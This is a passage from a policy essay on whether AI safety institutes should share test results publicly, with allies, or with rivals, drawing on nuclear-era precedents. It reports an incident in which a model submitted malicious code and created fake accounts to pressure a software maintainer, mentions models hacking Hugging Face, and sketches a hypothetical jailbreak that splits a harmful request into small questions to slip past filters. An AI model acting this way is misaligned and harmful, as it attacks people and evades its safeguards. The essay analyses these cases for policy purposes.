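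UK AISI's account of its own testing incident in July 2026 shows how much publication can add. In October, UK AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The model had submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Unlike the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the study names the model and describes what it did. Anthropic carried out a separate analysis, which is useful because UK AISI could be defensive about having run the test, and Anthropic about having trained the model.

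To rerun the test, an outside researcher would need the same kind of access to Mythos 5 that UK AISI had. The institute could not provide that access by publishing the study, because Anthropic decides who gets it. Readers can compare two explanations of the incident, but most can't test either one.

### Results that would help an attacker

The main objection to publishing everything is that some results, such as working jailbreaks and detailed weapons tests, amount to instructions for misuse. Bostrom supports involving outside researchers only if doing so does not disclose "too much sensitive information".

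Supporters of openness can accept that some results are dangerous to release and still favor publishing most of what the institutes learn. They would have the institutes delay a dangerous result until the developer has fixed the fault, or remove the dangerous details and publish the rest. Software security researchers have long given companies time to repair a flaw before describing it in public. Starting cautiously also keeps more options open, because an institute can't take back a result once it is out.

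Delaying publication works best when the problem can be fixed in the meantime. The developer of a closed model can change its filters so that a particular jailbreak stops working. A developer can't do that for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and instructions for growing a pathogen don't become safer with time. The number of results that delay can't make safe depends on whether safety results can be separated from dangerous capabilities, and the benefit of keeping them secret depends on how fast those capabilities spread anyway.

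The drawback of redaction is that it removes the most detail from tests of the most dangerous abilities, where a mistake would matter most. The institute or the developer usually decides what to remove, and either could be tempted to cut embarrassing material along with dangerous material. An institute could limit this by stating what kind of material it had withheld and when it would reconsider. But readers still couldn't tell whether the withheld material supported the published conclusion. Somebody outside the institute would have to check that against the full version.

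## The case for sharing within a circle of allies

People who favour a circle of allies accept that some results are too dangerous to publish, but they want trusted governments to share those results with each other. An allied institute could then check a redacted conclusion against the full version, which the public can't do. Several of the main proposals date from late 2024, just before the Network's first meeting. Some of their details are out of date, but most of the reasoning still applies.

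### What allies could gain

Some of the most useful material could never be published. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives examples of what institutes will want to exchange, such as the date a company plans to start training a model, or a data set of dangerous answers that models have given. A partner that receives the data set can check whether its own filters would catch those answers, whereas with only a published summary it would first have to reproduce them.

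Allies could also share the cost of testing. In October 2024, CSIS put most institutes' budgets at about $10 million a year, and Britain's at roughly £50 million. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. IAPS expected diminishing returns if every new institute ran the same general tests, and suggested that countries specialise. Japan, which is important to the chip supply chain, might work on overseeing computing power, while Britain and Canada might use their AI experts for research.

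Partners can also check one another's findings. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, they found that its hacking abilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. Outsiders can repeat much of that work because the model's weights are public. For an unreleased model, an allied institute may be the only outside body able to repeat the tests.

However, when allies divide the tests among themselves, each institute saves money but doesn't verify its partners' results. Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture", in which every institute depends on the same few methods. Allies could divide the routine tests but repeat the few whose results might delay a release.

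The last benefit is early warning. British testers evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the US institute received the results, according to IAPS. Such reports are even more useful to institutes without access to the model. When UK AISI showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, other governments wanted to learn from the work. Liz Kendall, the British minister responsible for the institute, described them as "extremely interested", according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

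### A design with four levels

None of the main proposals would share everything with every ally. Under Thurnherr's method for sorting information, the British and American institutes would first check whether an item contains a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak would help somebody build more powerful AI or do harm. If neither is true, they would share the item with the whole Network by default. If either is true, they would keep it from the Network, though they might still give it to a particular trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases one at a time.

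Combining this with other proposals gives a design with four levels.

**Public methods.** Institutes publish their evaluation standards, software and definitions of an AI incident. Thurnherr recommends sharing these within the Network, but most are safe to make public. This category also includes the Network's July 2026 guidance, which, according to UK AISI, advises on making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping logs.

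Members share early research, forecasts and test results for models already on the market with the whole Network. Thurnherr would consider sharing pre-release test results once the model is out, but would restrict them before then, when a leak could help the developer's competitors. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest a secure channel for technical details, like those that national financial intelligence units use to exchange information.

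Sensitive findings, which include urgent warnings and methods for testing national security risks, would go to a smaller group. Adan and colleagues would limit such methods to institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have the right security infrastructure. That points towards Five Eyes, but Philip Zelikow and colleagues, writing for the Hoover Institution (2024), warn against extending the group to Five Eyes as an "automatic reflex". Five Eyes grew out of cooperation on intercepting signals in the Second World War, which is a poor guide to who can help test AI. Zelikow and colleagues would start with the British and American institutes and judge each further ally on its merits.

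In practice, governments have tended to favour Five Eyes. Britain and Canada chose its channels for sensitive reports in October 2026. Two months earlier, security ministers from all five countries had discussed which model characteristics might call for extra government scrutiny, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026).

**Model access for one or two institutes.** Adan and colleagues advise against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. Some members have weaker cyber security than Britain and the United States, and companies may not want to show unreleased models to the EU's AI Office, which can regulate them. Companies also probably cooperate with Britain and the United States partly because they operate there and feel pressure from those governments. The Network as a body can't put the same pressure on them.

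### An invented example

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in 30 days, and UK AISI finds a way around the model's safeguards. The filters block requests for software that attacks a common type of hospital database. But if a user splits the request into small programming questions, the filters allow each one and the model helps put the pieces together.

| Day | Who learns of it | What they learn |
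|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer | The full technique, with prompts and logs |
| 2 | CAISI, which also has access to the model | The same material, so that its staff can repeat the attack |
| 6 | The smaller group of allies | The type of database at risk and the likely release date, but no prompts |
| 35 | The whole Network | The type of weakness, how the testers measured it, and a harmless version of the test |
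| 120 | The public | The general lesson, the testing method and whether the repair worked |

CAISI has confirmed the finding by day 6, so two tests support the warning to allies. The allies' cyber agencies can press hospitals to update the database software before the model comes out. The developer changes its filters on day 20 and, after both institutes test them again, releases the model on day 30. Other Network members can then use the harmless test on models sold in their own countries.

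The weak point is that UK AISI may need the developer's consent before it tells anyone else. The testers could avoid a delay of days by naming the recipients in the contract before testing starts. The allies also couldn't make the developer repair the fault, although the developer might find several informed governments harder to ignore than one.

The case is harder if CAISI discovers on day 4 that the same trick works on another company's model, which is already on sale in Japan and Kenya. The institutes should tell that company at once, but under the timetable above, the Japanese and Kenyan governments would hear nothing until day 35. Thurnherr suggests that less detailed versions of sensitive incident reports could go to the whole Network, and that could work here too. Members might get a short notice on day 6 to watch for attacks on the database, with no description of the trick. Even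 so, a hostile reader of the notice would learn that there was something to look for.

### Four conditions for the design to work

The design depends on four conditions, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on each of them.

Sharing at different levels depends on institutes being able to separate the sensitive parts of a finding from the rest. In the example, the harmless test has to be useful to Kenya without showing an attacker how to rebuild the original trick. Thurnherr doubts that the parts can always be cleanly separated, because methods for drawing out a dangerous ability in a test can also draw it out for misuse. Research that makes AI safer can also make it more reliable, and so more capable. If the useful and dangerous parts are often the same, most findings will stay with the smallest group, and the wider levels will have little to share.

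An ally that only receives findings adds risk without reducing anyone's work. IAPS noted in 2024 that Japan's institute planned to use other countries' evaluations and do no research and development of its own. CSIS wanted a member's influence to depend on the money, time and expertise it contributes, and suggested that new members show some minimum ability before joining. The Network's joint tests give some idea of how much each member has contributed.

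An institute without model access has less to offer, which in turn makes it less likely to get access. Specialisation helps somewhat, because a country can do useful work on standards or open-weight models without a company's cooperation.

The case for sharing assumes that members do not leak, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each institute had a 2% chance of leaking a given secret in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two institutes and about 18% with ten. The real chances are unknown and surely differ between members, so one careless institute could matter more than the size of the group. The long record of Five Eyes is the best available evidence on whether allies can keep secrets like these.

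Members can also pass on information without leaking it to an adversary. IAPS asked how findings about a model's capabilities would be shared between an institute that only does research and one that is part of a regulator. A company might tolerate the research institute knowing about a fault, but not the regulator's. For this reason, Zelikow and colleagues would keep the body that assesses threats separate from regulators, while letting it give them relevant information.

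The arrangement depends on the United States. Most of the companies involved are American, so the circle loses much of its value if Washington stops letting allies see their models. CSIS argued in 2024 that the United States had good reason to stay involved, because the Network's safety practices would mostly affect American companies and taking part would give the US government a chance to influence rules that the EU might apply to them. Zelikow and colleagues added that the leading companies' staff come from many countries, and that enough of them must believe the work makes more than one country safer.

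Zelikow and colleagues also give an example of how such a partnership can fail. Britain and the United States worked closely on nuclear research at first, but the relationship broke down and they later repaired it. A similar but much smaller break occurred with AI in 2026. In August, the Five Eyes security ministers committed to "enabling timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs. In September, UK AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days at the White House's request. So this condition can fail even between the two closest partners, though a short interruption is weak evidence about the long run.

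### Countries and developers outside the circle

An allied circle leaves out countries and developers whose mistakes can hurt everyone. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, raises this objection to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan argues that a biological weapon designed with an AI model's help would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Many developing countries are especially exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure has weak cyber defences.

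Ryan also doubts that a closed group can check what happens outside it, or persuade other countries to follow rules they had no part in writing. Amodei's coalition is broader than an arrangement for sharing test results, so not all of Ryan's criticism applies to such an arrangement. But a developer outside the circle could release a model with the weakness from the example because nobody had told the developer what to test for.

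Supporters of a small circle reply that its members can also belong to larger groups. Zelikow and colleagues want parallel institutions to pass on guidance and eventually standards to countries that are not involved in the most sensitive work. China could join a broader group on common safety problems if it created an AI institute. They compare this with nuclear policy, where countries that plan their defence together also belong to the much wider Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2024 Adan and colleagues suggested a similar compromise for the Network, with China as an associate member or particular Chinese research bodies as observers.

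Zelikow and colleagues also find the record of universal agreements discouraging, citing the Biological Weapons Convention. Ryan instead sees that treaty as a reason to start early on AI, since talks on checking compliance with it collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after about ten years of work. Governments could combine the two positions by exchanging jailbreaks among a few allies while negotiating inspections with everyone.

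The reply works better for methods than for warnings. A standard for testing safeguards is still useful to a Chinese or Emirati developer even a few months late, but news of a fault that attackers can already exploit may not be. The circle could warn the developer directly, but if the same fault still affected an American model, a warning detailed enough to act on could give a rival country a working attack on that model.

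## The case for national control before sharing with allies

When allies share quickly, a second government may get a dangerous finding, or the model itself, before the first has dealt with the danger. Trump administration officials object to this and want the United States to test each new American model and secure its own systems against what the model can do before giving partners access. Stan reports that a senior official gave this reason for the White House's September 2026 request to withhold new models from British testers, and described it as the policy for every new frontier model.

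### Why a government might want to go first

If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, the first people to run it on a country's power grid or tax system will get a list of unrepaired weaknesses. Until engineers fix them, the list is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so the government has a reason to limit who can run the model. An ally with the same model could produce much the same list, which a spy might steal. The ally's own intelligence service might also keep a flaw for espionage instead of reporting it.

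The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, sets out a procedure based on this reasoning. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and works with the government to choose those partners. Separately, the order directs agencies to strengthen military and civilian cyber defences and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. The intended beneficiaries include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

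The order rules out using this voluntary scheme to create a licensing requirement. It does not mention allied governments, so an allied institute would have to qualify as a trusted partner like anyone else.

A second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs defence and intelligence agencies to help willing companies prevent theft by vetting staff, securing data centres and resisting malicious distillation, in which somebody trains a copy of a model on its outputs. It also calls for a strategy from the secretary of state for sharing intelligence about threatening foreign AI with allies "as appropriate". Allies could therefore expect some American warnings about Chinese systems, but the memorandum contains no commitment to share information about American ones.

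Officials also worry about the number of recipients. When Britain asked for an exemption from American export controls in June 2026, an official called the request "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). The controls were meant to keep the models away from hostile intelligence services, and an exemption for British citizens and companies would have given access to a very large number of people whom no American agency had checked. This objection is weaker for a few dozen cleared testers at UK AISI.

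Some policy writers have made a fuller case for treating frontier AI as a national security secret. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, criticises AI companies for comparing their security with that of start-ups when they should expect the full force of foreign espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, makes a similar argument, emphasising the risk from insiders whom the Chinese government could pressure through family or money.

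These writers mainly want companies to guard their models better, which is compatible with letting a trusted ally test them. In another essay in the same series, Aschenbrenner wants close allies included in the American effort, under an arrangement like the wartime nuclear agreement with Britain. So although the case for better security is well developed, the argument for also making allies wait rests mostly on short statements by officials.

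### Britain and the atomic bomb

The nuclear agreement and its collapse are the closest precedent for the officials' proposal. By 1941 British scientists had concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, and their report helped persuade the United States to start a serious programme. Churchill and Roosevelt merged the two countries' work in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, including its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In a secret note the following year, the two leaders agreed to keep cooperating after the war.

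Congress ended most of the wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain and Canada through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The act created a category of "restricted data" that covered the design of atomic weapons and the production of their nuclear material. American officials could no longer pass such data to any other country, including these two partners. Most members of Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised Britain, but they knew about a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which had become public in February 1946. One of its sources was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint project.

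The case of Klaus Fuchs, which came to light later, was worse. Fuchs was a German-born physicist who had fled the Nazis and become a British subject. He began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941 and came to the United States with the British mission in late 1943. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that it had vetted its own people. At Los Alamos, Fuchs worked on how to detonate a plutonium bomb, and he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the weapon. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. By common estimates, espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

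The Fuchs case is good evidence for national control because the United States inherited a mistake in another country's vetting and did not find out for years. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's own historians still believed the project had escaped espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US*. An ally with no known leaks may therefore have leaks that nobody has found. Fuchs's confession in January 1950 also helped end talks about restoring nuclear cooperation.

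But Los Alamos had American spies too. Theodore Hall, a physicist, separately gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on sketches of some of its parts. Excluding the British would have kept out Fuchs, along with the British scientists who did useful work, but not Hall or Greenglass.

The British bomb counts against the policy. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build one, and British scientists drew on what they had learned at Los Alamos. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and its first successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The next year, Congress allowed the United States to share weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified, and the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958.

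The United States shut Britain, its closest ally, out of nuclear cooperation for almost 12 years, apart from some limited exchanges. Britain regained access by building the bomb that the law was supposed to keep from it. A defender of the McMahon Act could reply that a delay of several years is worth having, and that a British bomb did the United States little harm. That may be right, but Britain had to spend money and scarce expertise repeating work its ally had already done.

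### How far the analogy holds

The US government owned the atomic bomb and the factories that made it. Los Alamos appeared on no maps, and families arrived there under code names, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Frontier AI models, by contrast, belong to private companies that employ people from many countries and want customers everywhere. A developer will often sell a model abroad soon after the government reviews it, so the review protects a lead of only weeks in using the model. The company has to protect the model's weights for much longer.

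An allied institute is probably not the weakest point in that protection. A War on the Rocks article likens the leading labs' security to Swiss cheese and, drawing on Gladstone's report, suggests that Chinese intelligence can probably already reach important secrets, including model weights. Press accounts of the June controls mention other routes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says officials were alarmed after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports concern that a China-linked group had gained access to it. Neither account involves a leak from an allied institute.

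Stealing an AI model could do more damage than stealing a bomb design, because models are software. Even with Klaus Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, which took years and enormous factories. A thief with a model's weights would need only suitable chips to run it. This favours national control, at least over weights.

However, testers don't need the weights. They can send requests to a model on the developer's computers, and the developer can log what they do and cut them off. American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*. Unlike Fuchs, who left Los Alamos knowing how to build the bomb, a British tester using a hosted model learns what the model can do but not how to build it. That tester could still leave with jailbreaks or a list of software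 flaws.

A model also loses its value much faster than a bomb design. Bomb designs were worth stealing for decades, so the McMahon Act could keep Britain waiting for years. If rivals match a model after six months, a 30-day delay for allies takes up a sixth of the time in which early access is an advantage. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the June restrictions were hard to sustain because comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

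The short lifetime also limits how much security the delay can add. If each institute has a 2% chance of a leak per year, the invented figure used earlier, then sharing with one more institute adds about a 1 in 600 chance over 30 days. That estimate assumes leaks are spread evenly over the year, which would be wrong for a spy like Fuchs, who was already working for the Soviet Union when he arrived. An ally with a spy on its testing team might lose the secret in the first week.

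### What a delay costs an ally

Allied governments reply that attackers will not wait for them. A criminal group with a capable model can attack British hospitals and banks as well as American ones. The Jerusalem Post cites stronger cyber defences as a reason for the G7 countries to seek broader access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners included in the process so they could apply similar standards.

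American officials can answer that the wait is short. In *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, Starks (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, describes governments as "buying time". Cairncross, whose office made the September request, thinks AI has exposed old security problems more than it has created new ones. If he is right, allies can fix many of the problems without seeing the newest model. They also benefit from American work, since a patch for a widely used program protects everyone who installs it.

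That answer is weaker for software that only the ally uses. American agencies have little reason to spend their 30 days on a British benefits system, so it might not be examined with the new model until the wait is over. Patches can also create a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then use it against anyone slow to update. An ally that gets no advance warning may be slow to update.

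Whether the delay matters depends on when attackers get a comparable model. Suppose the United States and an ally each need 60 days with the model to repair their most important systems, and the ally starts 30 days later:

| Attackers get a comparable model on | United States | Ally |
|---|---|---|
| Day 40 | Not ready | Not ready |
| Day 75 | Ready since day 60 | 15 days of repairs left |
| Day 180 | Ready since day 60 | Ready since day 90 |

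The 30-day delay makes the ally finish too late only if attackers catch up between day 60 and day 90. But real repairs happen gradually, so if attackers caught up on day 40, the ally would still be worse off, with 10 days of work done compared with 40 in the United States. The delay does little harm if attackers are many months behind, but then the United States also has less need to start before its allies.

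Going first also has a drawback for the United States, because allied testers might find faults that its own agencies miss. A British report can change the repairs if it arrives in the second week, but may come too late if it arrives after release. Repeated delays could also persuade allies to rely less on American models. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were concluding "We'll build around what we can't", which resembles Britain's decision of 1947. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned that limits on access could undercut the administration's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

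### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a record of where leaks have come from. If a noticeable share come from allied testers, or if investigators find a spy in an allied institute, the United States has a good reason to make partners wait. If nearly all come from the companies and their contractors, it would be better to focus on tightening security there. The record would miss undetected leaks, as the Manhattan Project's did, so finding no leaks from allies would be some evidence that they are secure, but not proof.

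It would also help to know what American agencies do with the 30 days. The agencies could count the serious flaws they repair before partners get the model, and how many of those flaws also exist in allied systems. Going first gives the United States real protection if agencies make most repairs in the first month. If they need a year, a one-month head start still leaves most of their systems exposed, and allies lose time for little American gain.

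The value of allied testing is easier to measure. CAISI and UK AISI could test the same unreleased model separately for two weeks, then compare their findings. If the British testers regularly found serious faults that the Americans had missed, delaying British access would make American systems less safe. If the findings nearly always matched, early British testing would mainly benefit Britain.

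Outsiders will probably see little of this evidence. The American tests of hacking ability are classified, and neither government wants to publish a list of unrepaired flaws. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that a narrow group increasingly decides who may use these models, on terms that others cannot see. The United States could still show the evidence to an ally in confidence, without handing over the model, so that the ally could judge whether the wait was improving security.

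## The case for sharing safety work with rivals and non-allies

A government can limit what others do with its own country's models, but that gives it no protection against accidents with models built elsewhere. If a Chinese developer lost control of an AI agent that was good at hacking, the agent could attack American or British computers as easily as Chinese ones. Thieves who stole the weights of a poorly guarded Chinese model could use it against anyone. A government therefore has a selfish reason to help its rivals avoid accidents. It doesn't have to trust their intentions, as long as it believes they don't want accidents either.

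An accident could also look like an attack. After the July 2026 incident in its testing, UK AISI was able to contact those affected and explain. But if AI agents from a Chinese military laboratory attacked an American power company, officials in Washington might have only hours to decide whether China intended the attack. They would probably decide better if they already knew how Chinese laboratories tested agents and whom to call.

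This reasoning works less well for deliberate harm. A rival government may welcome help stopping its own criminals from misusing a model, but no safety method will stop that government from using the model against other countries.

### Which research rivals could share

Some kinds of safety research are riskier to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four research areas against four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, or help the rival more than one's own side. It might expose other national secrets, such as the weaknesses of a power grid that researchers must study to estimate the damage a hacking model could do. It might also let the rival cause harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

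| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

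Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, such as a procedure for protecting a company's model weights or a definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know. Their main danger is political, since governments and companies have used standards bodies to promote their own interests.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Rivals can agree beforehand what inspectors may look at. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn how its security works, and a country that helped design the checks could build in a way to cheat. Developing the checks in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make cheating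 harder.

Sharing testing software such as Inspect reveals little, but a rival could use a shared computing cluster to build something harmful. Evaluations are difficult to share safely because the techniques that draw out a model's full ability in a test can also improve the rival's own models. A test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to build that skill a way to measure progress. Rivals could avoid much of this risk by working together on less sensitive subjects, such as whether models produce false or biased content.

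Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easier areas to cooperate on, though they don't advise against the other two. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and focus on risk-management protocols or incident reporting.

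The ratings are expert judgements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits for others to study. That gap is significant, since protocols are safe partly because they reveal so little to a rival, and agreeing on the definition of an incident does not make two laboratories less likely to have one. Evaluation, the institutes' main work, is in the riskier half of the ranking.

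American and Chinese researchers already share a good deal without their governments' involvement. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it had kept that position. Most American papers in the field still have no foreign co-author.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has helped a rival with safety before. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. American engineers developed the first around 1960, when members of Congress worried about lightly guarded American weapons at allied air bases in Europe. President Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons in June 1962.

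Similar locks on Soviet weapons would make Americans safer too, because a rogue Soviet officer would find it harder to start a war. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It disclosed some of the information publicly, as when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at the University of Michigan in December 1962. Soviet officials could learn what the locks were for and roughly how they worked without learning how to build an American warhead.

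*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, links this kind of help to how complex the technology is. The early locks were simple enough for an American to explain without describing the weapon. Engineers later built the locks deep into the warhead so that tampering with one could disable the weapon. Explaining such a lock means explaining parts of the warhead too. Complex safety technology also depends on practical knowledge that is hard to write down, so engineers from both countries may have to work together for months. That gives each side more chances to learn what the other wants to hide.

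China and Pakistan got less help. When China asked for assistance with warhead locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warhead design. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration considered sharing the technology with Pakistan but instead provided training and equipment, including helicopters and night-vision goggles. Some Pakistani officials were wary of American locks anyway, because they suspected that a hidden switch might let the United States disable their weapons.

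An AI equivalent of the early locks would be a finding that fits in a paragraph, such as the discovery that a certain training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. A Chinese developer could act on it without seeing an American model. A monitoring system built around one model's internal workings would be more like the later locks, because explaining it fully would reveal a lot about the model.

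The Soviet Union eventually had locks on its own nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how much the American disclosures contributed. The case is therefore better evidence that a government can share a safety idea without revealing its weapon designs than that a rival will use the idea.

RAND also concludes from the locks that a history of contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. Such contact is easy to lose. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, recalls that China came late to nuclear safety and was eager to learn. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American allegations of Chinese spying. The countries later opened a nuclear security centre together outside Beijing, but NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear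 risks, says that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. American and Chinese specialists held unofficial talks at the centre in July 2026.

### Negative guidance to France

American scientists found a way to help France without handing over designs. France was an ally, but the 1958 change in American law that restored nuclear sharing with Britain did not cover France. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in *Foreign Policy* that American officials had used "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track.

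History News Network compares this to the game of twenty questions. Ullman dated the secret programme to 1973, but documents released later put its start in 1970–71. It covered ballistic missiles and weapons technology as well as safety, because the Nixon administration thought a more effective French nuclear force was in America's interest.

The US government disputed Ullman's account of the law and described the cooperation as confidential but legal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. A 1985 amendment to an older agreement with France had allowed the two countries to exchange some classified information on the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear activities.

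Negative guidance can reveal a lot. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining options, so 20 well-chosen questions could in principle identify one design among about a million. Even a single "no" can save a laboratory months of work on an approach that would have failed.

AI institutes could use the same method for safety. Suppose a Chinese laboratory describes how it plans to detect whether a model is deceiving its testers, and UK AISI replies that it tried a similar test, which missed obvious cases. The laboratory would learn not to rely on the test, and UK AISI would not have to reveal which model it used. But the method works equally well for improving a jailbreak or a cyberattack, and the French programme included help with weapons. The institute would have to restrict the subjects it discussed and keep track of what its answers revealed together.

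### American and Chinese talks in 2026

Official contact on AI between the United States and China is at a much earlier stage. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September 2026 and proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue. However, officials had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024.

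After Trump and Xi's summit in Washington, the U.S. and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the governments would tell each other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

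The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They disagreed about wider rules, with Trump rejecting global AI regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips earlier that week.

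These announcements do not provide for an exchange of test results. The incident channel could carry news that something had gone wrong, but it would not show CAISI how an unreleased Chinese model had done in a hacking test. The dialogue is broad enough to include testing methods if both governments want that. CAISI can already test Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 without China's help, while the leading American developers keep their weights secret. China therefore has more to gain from an exchange of results on released models, so the United States may be reluctant to offer one.

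The channel could still be valuable if officials use it before an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for the two governments to develop a habit of talking first. Officials who have already discussed small incidents will have some idea of what a normal report looks like.

### Countries outside both camps

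Most countries are neither close American allies nor rivals. Ryan objects that a closed circle leaves out people whom an accident would hurt, and this objection applies most directly to these countries. Their governments and hospitals may use both American and Chinese models without having an institute that can test either.

China is offering these countries an alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Governments that already suspect safety measures are being used this way will find it easier to believe if allied institutes also withhold ordinary safety results from them.

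Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, gave the Council an example of what exclusion can do. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer. Its staff tried to use closed American models for defense, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. A well-known company might get special access to a closed model next time, but a hospital in Pakistan probably would not.

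Non-allies can benefit from shared results without receiving working jailbreaks. For example, CAISI's published results on Kimi K3's safeguards are useful to any government considering the model. Urgent warnings are harder to share so widely. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. His proposal is compatible with the coalition of democracies he also supports.

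### Whether safety help lets a rival move faster

Fear of accidents may be partly what slows a rival down, and help with safety could remove that fear. The nuclear locks had something like this effect in the United States. They eased Congress's worries about keeping weapons at allied bases, and the number of American nuclear weapons in Europe kept rising through the 1960s.

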